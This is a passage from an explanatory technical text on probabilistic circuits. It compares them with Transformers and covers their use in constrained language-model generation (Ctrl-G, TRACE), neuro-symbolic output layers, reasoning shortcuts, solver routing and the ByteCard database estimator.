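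The hard distributions are also artificial. Researchers chose expanders, counts modulo 3 and overlapping parity constraints because they are hard for small circuits to represent, and the proofs do not show whether hospital records contain anything similar. Some engineered data probably does, such as messages encoded with an error-correcting code. The code adds many overlapping parity checks to each message, so a small circuit is unlikely to capture the result.

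A problem that is hard in general can be easy for the circuits that a designer actually uses. One such problem is multiplying two circuits with different vtrees. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is easy for "contiguous" circuits, in which every node covers an unbroken run of the variables in some fixed order. The paper's method rewrites one circuit to follow the other's vtree by finding hidden variables that separate the groups of variables in the new vtree. The size of the new circuit grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables needed at any one point, but for contiguous circuits that number stays small enough for the whole multiplication to take polynomial time, or slightly more.

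The NP-hardness result also does not prevent a designer from training a circuit and testing how well it fits. If the circuit fits new data well, it is adequate for that task. A poor fit is harder to interpret, because the training program may have missed a good circuit, or none of that size may exist. Adding nodes or dropping determinism might help, but the theorems do not show which to try.

Because of these limits, a circuit small enough to query may have to ignore some real dependence among the inputs. Exact answers about the circuit are still correct, but if it makes the hospital's decisions, the missing dependence can make those decisions worse. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, a 2026 comparison with language models, uses a rank argument like the one for the wards to bound how much dependence between two groups of variables a circuit of a given width can represent.

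## How far tractable models trail neural ones in practice

Researchers measure how much less accurate circuits are than neural networks on real text, images or patient records, because this gap can't be worked out from theorems about hard distributions. They train both kinds of model on the same data and compare how much probability each gives to new examples. A common score is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what came next, so a lower loss is better.

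*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, published in May 2026, compares circuits with Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A circuit represents whole sequences, but the ratio of two marginals gives the probability of the next token. The circuits had higher loss, which the paper attributes to how they form a prediction and how they combine information from earlier tokens.

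### Averaging probabilities

A circuit's prediction is a weighted average of fixed distributions, one for each hidden state, and the preceding text changes only the weights. If the average gives one token more than half the probability, at least one of the fixed distributions must do so too, and each can do this for only one token. A hidden Markov model with 128 states can therefore make such confident predictions for at most 128 different tokens, even if its vocabulary has 50,257. This is a problem for language, where the context often leaves little doubt about the next word.

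A Transformer instead computes a score for every token, called a logit, and applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. In principle, a summary of the context with only two numbers is then enough to predict any token with near certainty. The tokens can be pictured as points around a circle and the summary as an arrow from the centre. Each token's score depends on how far the arrow reaches in its direction, so a long enough arrow pointing at one token gives it almost all the probability.

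To measure the effect, the researchers swapped the two methods. Their Logit-HMM is a hidden Markov model that converts the log-probabilities of its hidden states into logits, and their Prob-Transformer averages fixed distributions as a circuit does. On a list of English words, the Penn Treebank (news text) and part of WikiText (Wikipedia articles), the logit version of each model had the lower loss. The Logit-HMM did about as well as the Transformer on the Penn Treebank. On the larger WikiText sample, it beat the Prob-Transformer but not the Transformer. These Transformers had only two layers and at most 13 million parameters, so the Logit-HMM is still far behind a modern language model. The ordinary hidden Markov model had about half as many parameters as the others, which may explain part of its higher loss.

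The Logit-HMM probably no longer supports efficient exact inference over arbitrary variables. Setting a missing word's input to 1 no longer sums it out, because softmax divides by a total that depends on all the earlier words. It still gives the exact probability of a complete sequence or of its opening. But the obvious way to sum out one missing word in the middle is to try all 50,257 possibilities, and two missing words have about 2.5 billion combinations.

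### Routes fixed in advance

A Transformer uses the input to determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction and how strongly, whereas a circuit that follows a vtree combines groups of variables at points the designer chose before training.

Separation rank measures how much dependence a function can express between two groups of variables, A and B. It is the smallest R for which

f(A, B) = g₁(A) h₁(B) + … + g_R(A) h_R(B).

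For discrete variables, the separation rank is the rank of the table used earlier for the hospital wards. The joint distribution of fever and test result has separation rank 2. It needs more than one term because the two are dependent, and two terms are enough, one for infected patients and one for uninfected patients. If two tokens are always equal and each can take 500 values, the rank is 500, because each value needs its own term. For 16 independent such pairs, with one member of each pair in A and the other in B, the ranks multiply to 500^16, or about 10^43.

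A circuit can easily reach this rank if its vtree joins each token directly to its copy. Each pair then needs a mixture of 500 branches, and a product joins the 16 mixtures. But if the vtree puts all the originals on one side of the root and all the copies on the other, the rank cannot exceed the circuit's width where the two sides meet, so a circuit a few hundred nodes wide has a rank of at most a few hundred. The paper derives upper limits of about the same order for Transformers and for circuits on the most favourable partition, but a circuit can approach its limit only on partitions that suit its vtree.

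The researchers tested this on two artificial data sets. In the "adjacent" data, a copy immediately follows each random token. In the "distant" data, the second half of the sequence repeats the first. One vtree pairs neighbouring tokens, and the other pairs each token in the first half with its copy in the second.

| Loss | Vtree pairs neighbours | Vtree pairs the two halves | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
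| Adjacent data | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant data | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

With the right vtree, the circuit comes close to the Transformer. With the wrong one, it seems to have learned nothing about copying. About half the tokens are random, so a perfect copier has a loss only on those, while a model that cannot copy has the same loss on every token, about twice as much overall. The mismatched circuits' losses are just over twice the Transformer's. (The paper describes counting only the second half of the distant sequences, but a perfect copier's loss would then be near zero, so the figures suggest that it counted every token.)

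Real text contains both nearby and distant dependencies, so no single vtree suits all of it. To measure the effect of fixed routes in general, the researchers also trained Transformers that could pass information only along a fixed tree. On a mixture of the two artificial data sets, the unrestricted Transformer had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.15 and 3.31 for the restricted ones. On the Penn Treebank, the losses were 3.818, 3.827 and 3.871. These differences on real text are small, at most 0.053, so fixed routes probably do not explain much of the circuits' deficit there. The question remains open, however, because a restricted Transformer can still adjust how much weight it gives to each token it is allowed to see.

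A designer can also combine circuits with different vtrees under one sum node. Marginals remain exact, but the combined circuit no longer follows a single vtree, so it may be hard to multiply by a circuit for a decision rule.

| Loss | Best single vtree | Mixture of pretrained circuits | Mixture trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both artificial data sets | 6.219 | 5.431 | 6.117 |
| Airline travel queries | 6.975 | 6.779 | 6.755 |
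| Penn Treebank | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |

The mixture helped on artificial data and a little on travel queries, but made no difference on the Penn Treebank. Even the loss of 5.431 is surprisingly high. A mixture that weights two circuits equally gives every sequence at least half the probability that the better circuit gives it. Its loss on a whole sequence is therefore at most log 2, or 0.69, above the better circuit's, which is about 0.02 per token for 32 tokens. If the components had matched the best circuits in the first table, the mixture would have reached about 3.17. The poor result therefore seems to come from training rather than from a limit on what mixtures of vtrees can represent. The paper calls training such circuits an open challenge.

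### Larger circuits

Most progress on real data has come from giving circuits more hidden states and training them for longer. The usual image benchmark is ImageNet32, a set of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Scores are given in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value of one pixel using the model's probabilities.

In 2023, latent variable distillation improved the score of a tree-shaped circuit from 4.82 to 4.39, where lower is better. The method uses a trained neural network to sort the training examples into groups, which become the starting values of the circuit's hidden variables. Without it, training can produce hidden states that are not very useful.

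Faster software then gave slightly better results without a neural teacher. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) introduced PyJuice, which groups a circuit's nodes into blocks so that a graphics processor can load each input once per block instead of once per node. On a circuit with 159 million edges, PyJuice took 8.8 seconds for one pass through 60,000 training examples, compared with 41.1 seconds for the fastest earlier system. The same type of circuit reached 4.33 on ImageNet32, which Liu and colleagues attribute to longer training and a wider search for good settings.

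This 4.33 is not directly comparable with the 3.72 of the variational diffusion model, a neural model from 2021 that generates images by gradually removing noise. The circuit results above come from images whose colours had gone through a conversion that discards some information, which makes them easier to predict. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its circuit scored 4.01 with the lossy conversion and 4.62 with a lossless one. Only the 4.62 can be compared with the neural model's score.

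Their circuits are larger because they use fewer weights per hidden state. A full layer that connects h inputs to h sums has h² weights. A Monarch layer replaces it with two sparse layers that have 2h^1.5 weights in total and still connect every input to every sum. With 262,144 hidden states, this reduces the weights from about 69 billion to 268 million. The new layers contain only sums over the same variables, so the circuit stays smooth and decomposable.

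The table compares these circuits with neural models on the same benchmarks, using the lossless image scores. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. The neural text model is SEDD, a diffusion model, and its figures are upper bounds.

| Benchmark | Monarch circuit, 2025 | Neural model |
|---|---|---|
| text8, bits per character | 1.57 | 1.47 (2024) |
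| One Billion Word, perplexity | 190 | 40 (2024) |
| ImageNet32, bits per dimension | 4.62 | 3.72 (2021) |
| ImageNet64, bits per dimension | 4.33 | 3.40 (2021) |

The circuit comes closest on text8, which uses only 27 distinct characters. It beats an older diffusion model there, D3PM, which scored 1.61, and generates a sample about 200 times faster. It is far behind with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. On ImageNet32 it also trails RealNVP, a neural model from 2017 that scored 4.28. The 0.9-bit gap to the 2021 model adds up to about 2,800 bits over the 3,072 colour values in an image. Part of this gap may arise because Zhang and colleagues modelled each 8 by 8 patch separately, so the circuit could not capture dependencies between patches.

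Adding more hidden states brings smaller and smaller gains. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (October 2026), Shao and Liu measured how much mutual information (the number of bits that one part reveals about the other) trained circuits capture between two parts of an ImageNet32 image. Doubling the number of hidden states raises the maximum a circuit can capture by one bit, but the trained circuits gained only 0.23 bits per doubling on average. With 2,048 states, they captured 3.62 bits out of a possible 11. The mutual information in the images themselves, estimated with a neural network, was at least 8.37 bits.

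The hidden states could thus have carried more than twice as much information between the two parts as they did, so the shortfall comes at least partly from training. Shao and Liu prove that if all hidden states start identical, standard training methods keep them identical, so the circuit never learns dependence between the parts. Random starting values avoid this extreme case, but some work much better than others. The researchers found that measurements taken early in training can identify the better ones.

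Finding a good graph for the circuit also remains difficult. In *SymCircuit*, Ju (2026) trained a Transformer to propose circuit structures. On a small standard data set, it closed 93% of the gap to LearnSPN, the 2013 method described earlier.

### Letting the input choose the branch

The sum nodes of an ordinary circuit use the same weights for every input. A more flexible design places several centre points among the possible inputs and sends each input to the branch with the nearest centre, dividing the inputs into regions called Voronoi cells. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, March 2026) showed that this design generally rules out exact inference, even for a single sum node whose branches treat all variables as independent.

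Suppose a patient has two independent readings, each evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the centres are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The patient goes to the first branch if the second reading is higher than the first, which has a probability of one half. Within that region, each reading on its own can still take any value from 0 to 1, so a program that integrates over each reading separately and multiplies the results, as a circuit does at a product node, gets 1 instead of one half. The calculation is easy to do another way with two readings, but computing such integrals is #P-hard with many.

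Exact inference is possible again if the regions match the circuit's products. Whenever a product separates the variables into two groups, a program must be able to decide whether an input lies in a region by checking each group separately. "Temperature above 38 and heart rate above 100" meets this condition, but "second reading higher than the first" does not. Sidheekh and Natarajan build circuits that meet it by placing separate centres within each group and using every combination of the resulting cells. With K cells in each of two groups, inference takes up to K² times as long. These circuits can only approximate a slanted boundary, using a series of steps.

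A designer can also keep the slanted cells and accept bounds instead of exact answers. The program fits one box inside each cell and another around it, then integrates over the boxes, which is easy for a circuit. The table gives average log-likelihoods (higher is better) for one type of circuit on two standard data sets.

| Circuit | 6 variables | 43 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.55 | −25.43 |
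| Matched regions, exact | 0.55 | −25.36 |
| Slanted cells, bounds only | 5.10 to 6.77 | −26.46 to −8.95 |

The exact version was hardly better than an ordinary circuit. Slanted cells fit the small data set far better, but with 43 variables the upper bound on a record's probability density is about 40 million times the lower bound, so an auditor could do very little with these bounds. The researchers did not split the boxes into smaller ones in this test. Doing so narrows the bounds, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of variables.

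### Giving up some queries

Other designs use neural networks inside the circuit and accept that some questions become intractable. *Probabilistic Neural Circuits* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) puts the variables in a fixed order and uses small neural networks to set the weights of each sum from the values of earlier variables. A program can still sum out variables at the end of the order, because the weights at each sum add up to 1. Once everything below a sum has been summed out, the sum contributes a factor of 1 whatever weights the network outputs. Earlier variables cannot be summed out this way, because the networks take their values as input.

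If temperature comes before the test result in the order, the circuit cannot efficiently answer a question about patients with a test result but no temperature reading. Reversing the order would fix that case but make it hard to answer questions about patients with a temperature reading but no test result. The queries the circuit can answer efficiently are much like those a Transformer can answer, since a Transformer also gives exact probabilities for the beginning of a sequence.

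The neural circuit fit MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, much better than ordinary circuits did. It scored 0.87 bits per dimension, compared with 1.32 for an ordinary circuit with the same layout and 1.14 for the best ordinary circuit in the comparison. As a classifier, it was less accurate than an earlier type of circuit, at 98.0% against 99.4%. Zuidberg Dos Martires suspects overfitting, because the neural circuit classified every training image correctly.

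In a conditional sum-product network, a neural network takes as input some features that are always available and sets the weights of a circuit over the remaining variables. Queries about those variables are exact for any given patient, but the model, like an ordinary classifier, has no distribution over its input features.

### Where the gap is small

On simple images, ordinary circuits can compete with some neural models. The best ordinary circuit scores 1.14 on MNIST, better than the 1.27 and 1.90 of the two neural models in the same comparison, though both neural models date from 2019. Circuits also do well when the designer knows the pattern of dependence in advance, as the copying experiments show. A form with fixed fields may come close to meeting that condition, but free text does not.

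The most useful case for audits is probably tabular data, with one row per person and one column per variable. Hospital admissions and loan applications often come in this form. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that TabPC, a tree-structured circuit published earlier that year, matches or outperforms diffusion models on standard benchmarks for generating such tables, with a fraction of the compute. TabPC needs no neural network and can compute exact marginals over any set of columns.

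## Joining an exact component to a neural network

Because circuits perform much worse than neural networks on text and images, designers often keep the neural network and give an exact component a narrower job beside it. These hybrid systems offer different guarantees depending on that job, which might be to steer a language model as it generates text, rule out invalid combinations of a network's outputs, or answer queries from a language model.

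### Steering a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities that depend on the text so far. Suppose a hospital uses one to write advice for patients, and every note must mention fluids. Putting this in the prompt will usually work, but not always. To build the rule into the writing itself, a program would draw each token x with a probability proportional to

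P(x given the text so far) × P(rule will be met given the text so far and x).

The language model supplies the first factor. The second is a sum over all continuations that meet the rule, and there are far too many to list.

*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) computes the second factor with a hidden Markov model instead. Its system, GeLaTo, draws many sentences from the language model and trains the hidden Markov model to imitate them, which is called distillation. This training doesn't use the rule, so a user can change the rule later without retraining either model.

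Suppose each note has exactly two tokens, each either "rest" or "fluids", and the rule requires "fluids" to appear at least once. The language model starts with "rest" 90% of the time. If the first token is "fluids", the rule is already met, but if it is "rest", the second has to be "fluids". Suppose that after "rest", the hidden Markov model gives a probability of 0.25 to a next state that produces "fluids" 60% of the time, and 0.75 to one that produces it 20% of the time. The probability of meeting the rule after "rest" is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3.

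| First token | Language model | Rule will be met | Product | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rest | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| fluids | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

If the program draws "rest", it repeats the calculation for the second token. A second "rest" would make the rule impossible to meet, so its product is 0 and the program has to write "fluids".

### Why an approximate model can guarantee compliance

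The hidden Markov model is only a rough copy of the language model. If the language model would actually follow "rest" with "fluids" 40% of the time, not 30%, the correct probability of starting with "rest" would be 0.36 / 0.46, or 78%, rather than the program's 73%. But every note the program writes would still mention fluids.

This is because the second factor adds up the probabilities of continuations that meet the rule. When no continuation meets it, the sum is exactly 0, whatever numbers the hidden Markov model contains. The program therefore never writes a token that makes the rule impossible to meet, and by the end of the text the rule has been met. Errors in the hidden Markov model only change how often each valid text appears. At worst, the model could wrongly give every valid continuation a probability of 0, leaving the program with no token to write.

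The guarantee covers only the rule as written, so "Avoid fluids" would satisfy a rule that the text must mention fluids. The probability of 0.3 is exact for the hidden Markov model, but it is the wrong figure for an auditor who wants to know how often the language model itself writes "fluids" after "rest".

A simpler program could guarantee compliance by blocking only tokens that make the rule impossible to meet. In the example, it would leave "rest" at 90% and then force "fluids" at the end. With longer texts, this can attach the required phrase to an unrelated sentence. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". The blocking method attached the phrase to a garbled fragment about something else, while their system, Ctrl-G, wrote about a man and a woman walking in the park.

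### Rules as finite automata

GeLaTo handles only rules about which keywords must appear. Ctrl-G handles any rule written as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one token at a time. The current state and the token determine the next state, and a text satisfies the rule if the automaton finishes in a state designated as accepting.

An automaton that enforces the rule that "drink fluids" must appear needs only three states: one for the start, one for having just read "drink", and one for having seen the whole phrase. From the second state, "fluids" leads to the third, another "drink" changes nothing, and any other word leads back to the start. Once the automaton reaches the third state, it stays there. Users can combine automata with "and", "or" and "not", though the result may be large. For example, an automaton that checks for five different words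 in any order needs 32 states to record which ones have appeared.

Before writing anything, the program works backwards from the end of the text. For each position t, hidden state z and automaton state s, it computes the probability A that the automaton will accept the finished text:

A(t, z, s) = Σ over z′ of P(z′ given z) × Σ over x of P(x given z′) × A(t+1, z′, s′).

Here z′ is the next hidden state, x is the next token, and s′ is the automaton state that x leads to from s. At the end of the text, A is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. While generating text, the program tracks how likely each hidden state is and looks up the values of A. This is much like multiplying two circuits with the same vtree, because the hidden Markov model and the automaton both process the text from left to right.

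The time is proportional to n × m × h² for n tokens, m transitions in the automaton and h hidden states. It therefore grows linearly with the length of the text and the number of transitions in the rule's automaton, but quadruples when the number of hidden states doubles.

### Compliance, quality and speed

Using GPT-2 Large and a hidden Markov model of 4,096 states, GeLaTo included all the required words in every sentence it generated for CommonGen, a benchmark in which each sentence must include three to five given words. Two earlier methods scored 97.9% and 88.8%. GeLaTo's sentences were also closer to human-written ones than those of the earlier method that scored 97.9%, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlapping phrases) of 34.1 against 28.2. But at its best setting, GeLaTo took about 50 seconds to generate a sentence with three required words, compared with 9 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

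Ctrl-G paired a language model of 7 billion parameters with a hidden Markov model of 32,768 states. The combined system had to continue stories or fill gaps in them, using given phrases, a given number of words, or both. Human raters, who did not know these constraints, scored the quality of the writing from 1 to 5.

| | GPT-4 | Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|
| Rule met, continuing a story | 57% | 100% |
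| Rule met, filling a gap | 36% | 100% |
| Quality, continuing a story | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| Quality, filling a gap | 3.44 | 3.67 |
| Rule met and quality above 3, continuing a story | 56% | 92% |
| Rule met and quality above 3, filling a gap | 24% | 79% |

GPT-4 is now an old model, and current models probably follow such instructions much more often, but they still can't guarantee compliance. Meeting the rule also doesn't ensure a high score. In the last row, about a fifth of the passages Ctrl-G wrote to fill gaps met the rule but scored 3 or lower.

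The same is true of reasoning. On 293 school maths problems, the language model's solutions left out at least one number given in the question. When Ctrl-G steered the model to use every number, accuracy on these problems rose by 3.4 percentage points, but only to 28.3%.

One weakness is that the hidden Markov model retains little information about the preceding text. Its current state is the only link between past and future, and a choice among 32,768 states can carry at most 15 bits of information. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that changing "coach" to "employee" in a sentence about someone being fired barely changed a standard hidden Markov model's predictions of what came next. In the paper's version, the language model's internal representation of the text sets the probabilities of the current hidden state,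 and an ordinary hidden Markov model then predicts the text that follows.

On CommonGen this raised the BLEU score from 29.0 to 32.1, and on a separate task it added only 14% to the time GPT-2 took to generate text. Compliance stayed at 100% because, if no continuation meets the rule, the chance of meeting it is 0 from every hidden state, whatever probabilities the neural network assigns to those states.

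### Replacing the rule with a score

No automaton can define "polite" or "not toxic". *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces the rule with a score learned from examples. Each token has a weight between 0 and 1, and a text's score is the product of its tokens' weights. If each insult is a token with a weight of 0.1 and every other token has a weight of 1, a text with two insults scores 0.01. The program multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the expected score of the finished text, which it can compute exactly under the hidden Markov model.

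TRACE doesn't guarantee acceptable text, because a token with a low weight is unlikely but still possible. Each token also has the same weight in every context, so the score misses insults made up of harmless words. Weng and colleagues confirmed that neural classifiers measure toxicity better than these weights do.

Even so, TRACE worked well in their tests. They had GPT-2 Large continue each of 10,000 prompts 25 times. TRACE cut the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, according to an automatic classifier, from 25.4% to 1.6%. The text became slightly less fluent by one measure and took about 10% longer to generate. Learning the weights for a new attribute takes seconds. They fitted weights for the speaking styles of 76 characters in about three seconds each.

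### Ruling out invalid outputs

An exact component can also come after a neural network and correct its predictions. Suppose a network that classifies chest X-rays gives bacterial pneumonia a probability of 0.6 and infection a probability of 0.5. If it treats the two as independent, it gives a probability of 0.3 to bacterial pneumonia without infection, an impossible combination.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, prevent this by replacing the network's last layer with

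P(y given x) = q(y given x) × c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here x is the input and y is a combination of labels. The distribution q is a probabilistic circuit whose weights the network sets for each input. The circuit c outputs 1 if the labels obey the rules and 0 if they don't, so invalid combinations get a probability of exactly 0. Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

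| Pneumonia | Infection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.29 |

Here Z is 0.7. The probability of pneumonia falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and the probability of infection rises from 0.5 to 0.71. With hundreds of labels, there are too many combinations to list, but if q and c follow the same vtree, a program can multiply them and find Z in one upward pass. It does this during training too, so the network learns to predict with the rules applied.

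One test of the layer used maps from the computer game Warcraft II. The network receives a map divided into a 12 by 12 grid and must mark the route from one corner to the opposite one whose squares have the lowest total weight. A set of marked squares is valid only if it forms a connected path.

| Method | Valid path | Exactly the right path | Squares marked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
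| Network trained with a penalty for invalid paths | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

The ordinary network gets nearly every square right, but one wrong square can break a path. Penalizing invalid paths during training helps only a little, because nothing enforces validity afterwards. With the new layer, every path is valid, and more paths are exactly right than without it. On a simpler task with 4 by 4 grids, the layer again produces only valid paths, but 37.6% are correct.

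The labels are therefore guaranteed never to contradict the rules, whatever the input. Given a photograph of a cat, the X-ray network would still return a medically consistent diagnosis.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Sometimes the rules connect the labels to intermediate concepts that the network has to recognise. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, works this way. In its best-known test, a network processes images of two handwritten digits and the system has to give their sum. The training data labels each pair of images with its sum, without labelling the individual digits.

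Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, summarise the calculation as a sum over all possible concepts c:

P(y given x) = Σ over c of P(y given c, rules) × P(c given x).

For example, the network might assign the first digit a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 5, and the second a probability of 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 3. Two combinations add up to 8, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, so the probability of 8 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a circuit to make such calculations practical when there are many concepts.

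Training rewards the network only for correct sums, so it may learn to get them without recognising the digits. Suppose every training pair has one even and one odd digit. The network could read each even digit as one higher than it is, and each odd digit as one lower. It would read 2 and 5 as 3 and 4, which still add up to 7. The network would get every training sum right while misreading all ten digits. Given two odd digits, such as 3 and 5, it would read them as 2 and 4, and the answer would be 6 instead of 8.

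Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. The network fits the training labels as well as any network could, but its concepts do not mean what their names suggest. More data of the same kind does not help, because the shortcut already gives all the right labels. Marconato and colleagues also show how to count shortcuts by checking every possible relabelling of the concepts and keeping those that leave all the training labels correct. In this example, if one network reads both digits, only two relabellings pass, the true one and the shortcut.

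There are several known remedies, and the example shows why they don't all work equally well.

| Remedy | Effect on the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Add other kinds of training pair, such as two 4s | Removes it, since the network would read 5 and 5 and answer 10 |
| Train on products as well as sums | Removes it, since 2 × 5 would become 3 × 4 |
| Label some of the digits | Removes it, since the labels contradict the network's reading |
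| Train the network to reconstruct the images from its concepts | Leaves it in place, since all ten digits still have different names |

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of reconstruction and of labelling concepts. Labelling can be laborious, but a few labels may be enough with the right network. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that one labelled example per concept, used in a network that compares inputs with stored prototypes, raised DeepProbLog's score for recognising concepts from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on another benchmark. But designers cannot count on such results everywhere. A survey, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts.

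Shortcuts are a particular problem for audits. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a self-driving car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still makes the right decision every time. But if someone reuses it in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives at the pedestrians. An auditor could use exact inference to confirm that the ambulance's circuit never drives on when "pedestrian" is true, but the network doesn't set "pedestrian" to true when there are pedestrians in the road.

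### Passing questions to an exact solver

A language model can also leave the calculation to an exact program. If a doctor asks how likely an infection is after a positive test, the model translates the question into a query for the hospital's circuit. The correct query, P(I=1 given T=1), returns 0.5. The guarantee of exactness covers the circuit's calculation but not the model's translation. If the model instead writes P(T=1 given I=1), the circuit returns 0.9, which is the probability that an infected patient tests positive.

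Most recent accuracy figures for this arrangement come from solvers for arithmetic, logic and optimisation, but similar errors could occur with a circuit. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) tested a small language model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A router sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions straight to exact solvers and only word problems to the language model. In the comparison system, the language model has the same solvers but must decide when and how to call them.

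| Correct answers | Router | Language model calling solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 95% |
| Algebra | 100% | 76% |
| Logic | 100% | 59% |
| Word problems | 93.3% | 5% |
| All | 98.3% | 58.7% |

More than half of the overall gap comes from word problems, and that part has little to do with routing, because the router let the model reason at length while the other system had to respond with a single call. On the other three types, the router's lead is about 23 percentage points. The language model often didn't call the logic solver at all, and its algebra calls were often malformed. An automaton like those in Ctrl-G could force each call into a valid format, but the call could still encode the wrong problem.

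The router is itself a set of finite automata that read a question as a sequence of up to 15 symbols, such as "number", "operator" or "name". It sent all 100 test questions to the right solver, but the questions came from three data sets with very distinct formats, and Sadhu and colleagues note that unusual wording could still cause routing errors. Handwritten rules also routed every question correctly. A version of the router trained differently sent 9 of the 25 word problems to the wrong solver.

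Routing is harder when the solvers have similar uses. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter language model chose among three logic solvers for 500 questions from five benchmarks. It picked the intended solver 86% of the time. It made no mistakes on two benchmarks and scored 92% and 85% on two others, which implies 53% on the fifth. Some of the unintended choices may have been harmless, because more than one solver can handle simple if-then rules.

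Even a correctly routed question can get a misleading answer if the solver relies on an assumption the user doesn't know about. The logic solver in the Raspberry Pi study treats anything it cannot derive as false. If a patient's record contains no information about allergies, such a solver would answer "no" when asked whether the patient has any.

Some errors come from ambiguous wording in the question. In one word problem, a man with 40 cannolis buys 60 more, and also buys 40 fewer ears of corn than "the number of cannolis". The expected answer uses the 60 cannolis he bought. Both language models tested used the 100 he then had, and calculated correctly from there. An exact solver would have given the same wrong answer if it had started from the same reading.

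A language model can also write a solver once and reuse it, which gives an auditor one program to inspect instead of a new translation for every question. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (August 2026) tested this on problems of maximising revenue under models of how customers choose. It reports that programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4 matched the best known result on all 628 problems of one type. Asking a model to solve each problem separately brought no improvement. These problems have a special structure that makes them tractable, and passing 628 tests does not guarantee that a program is always right. For that, someone would have to prove the program correct, as Bryant and colleagues did for their checker.

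## Where such components have been used

Engineers have used exact probabilistic inference for decades, though rarely with language models. Three well-documented applications are in a data warehouse, a testbed for spacecraft power systems and a monitor for unmanned aircraft.

| System | Status | Exact component | Size | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteCard | Production use | One tree-shaped Bayesian network per database table | About 4 megabytes per table | How to carry out a database query |
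| ADAPT diagnosis | Operational prototype, on the ground | Bayesian network compiled into a circuit | 503 variables | Which parts of a power system have failed |
| Bayesian part of R2U2 | Research demonstration | Small Bayesian networks compiled into circuits | Six variables in one example | Whether a sensor has failed or an attack is under way |

The developers chose exact inference because it was fast, predictable or accurate enough for the job. None has reported using it to audit the component itself, for example by checking whether any combination of readings could lead to a particular diagnosis.

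### ByteCard: row counts in a data warehouse

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, analyses its internal data with a system called ByteHouse. There are usually many ways to carry out a query, and the fastest depends on how many rows each step will produce. *ByteCard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the component that estimates these row counts, which was already making millions of estimates in ByteHouse's live clusters when the paper was written.

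Suppose an advertising table has 100 million rows, of which 30% are for phones and 40% are short videos. If 90% of the phone advertisements are short videos, 27 million rows match both conditions. An estimator that treats the two columns as independent calculates only 12 million. A Bayesian network with an arrow from platform to content type stores the 90%, so it calculates the correct number, 100 million × 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 million.

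ByteHouse uses such figures to decide how to read a table. If few rows match, it reads the most selective columns first and fetches the other columns only for rows not yet ruled out. If most rows match, reading all the columns in one pass is faster.

ByteCard has three estimators, and only one of them does exact inference.

| Quantity | Method | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in one table that match some conditions | Tree-shaped Bayesian network with variable elimination | Exact for the model |
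| Rows produced by joining several tables | FactorJoin, which combines the networks with counts for ranges of the shared columns | Estimated upper bound |
| Number of distinct values in a column | RBX, a neural network | Estimate |

ByteCard learns a tree-shaped network for each table from a sample of its rows, using Chow and Liu's method. In Han and colleagues' tests on three data sets, the networks averaged 3.6 to 4.3 megabytes per table and took two to three minutes to train.

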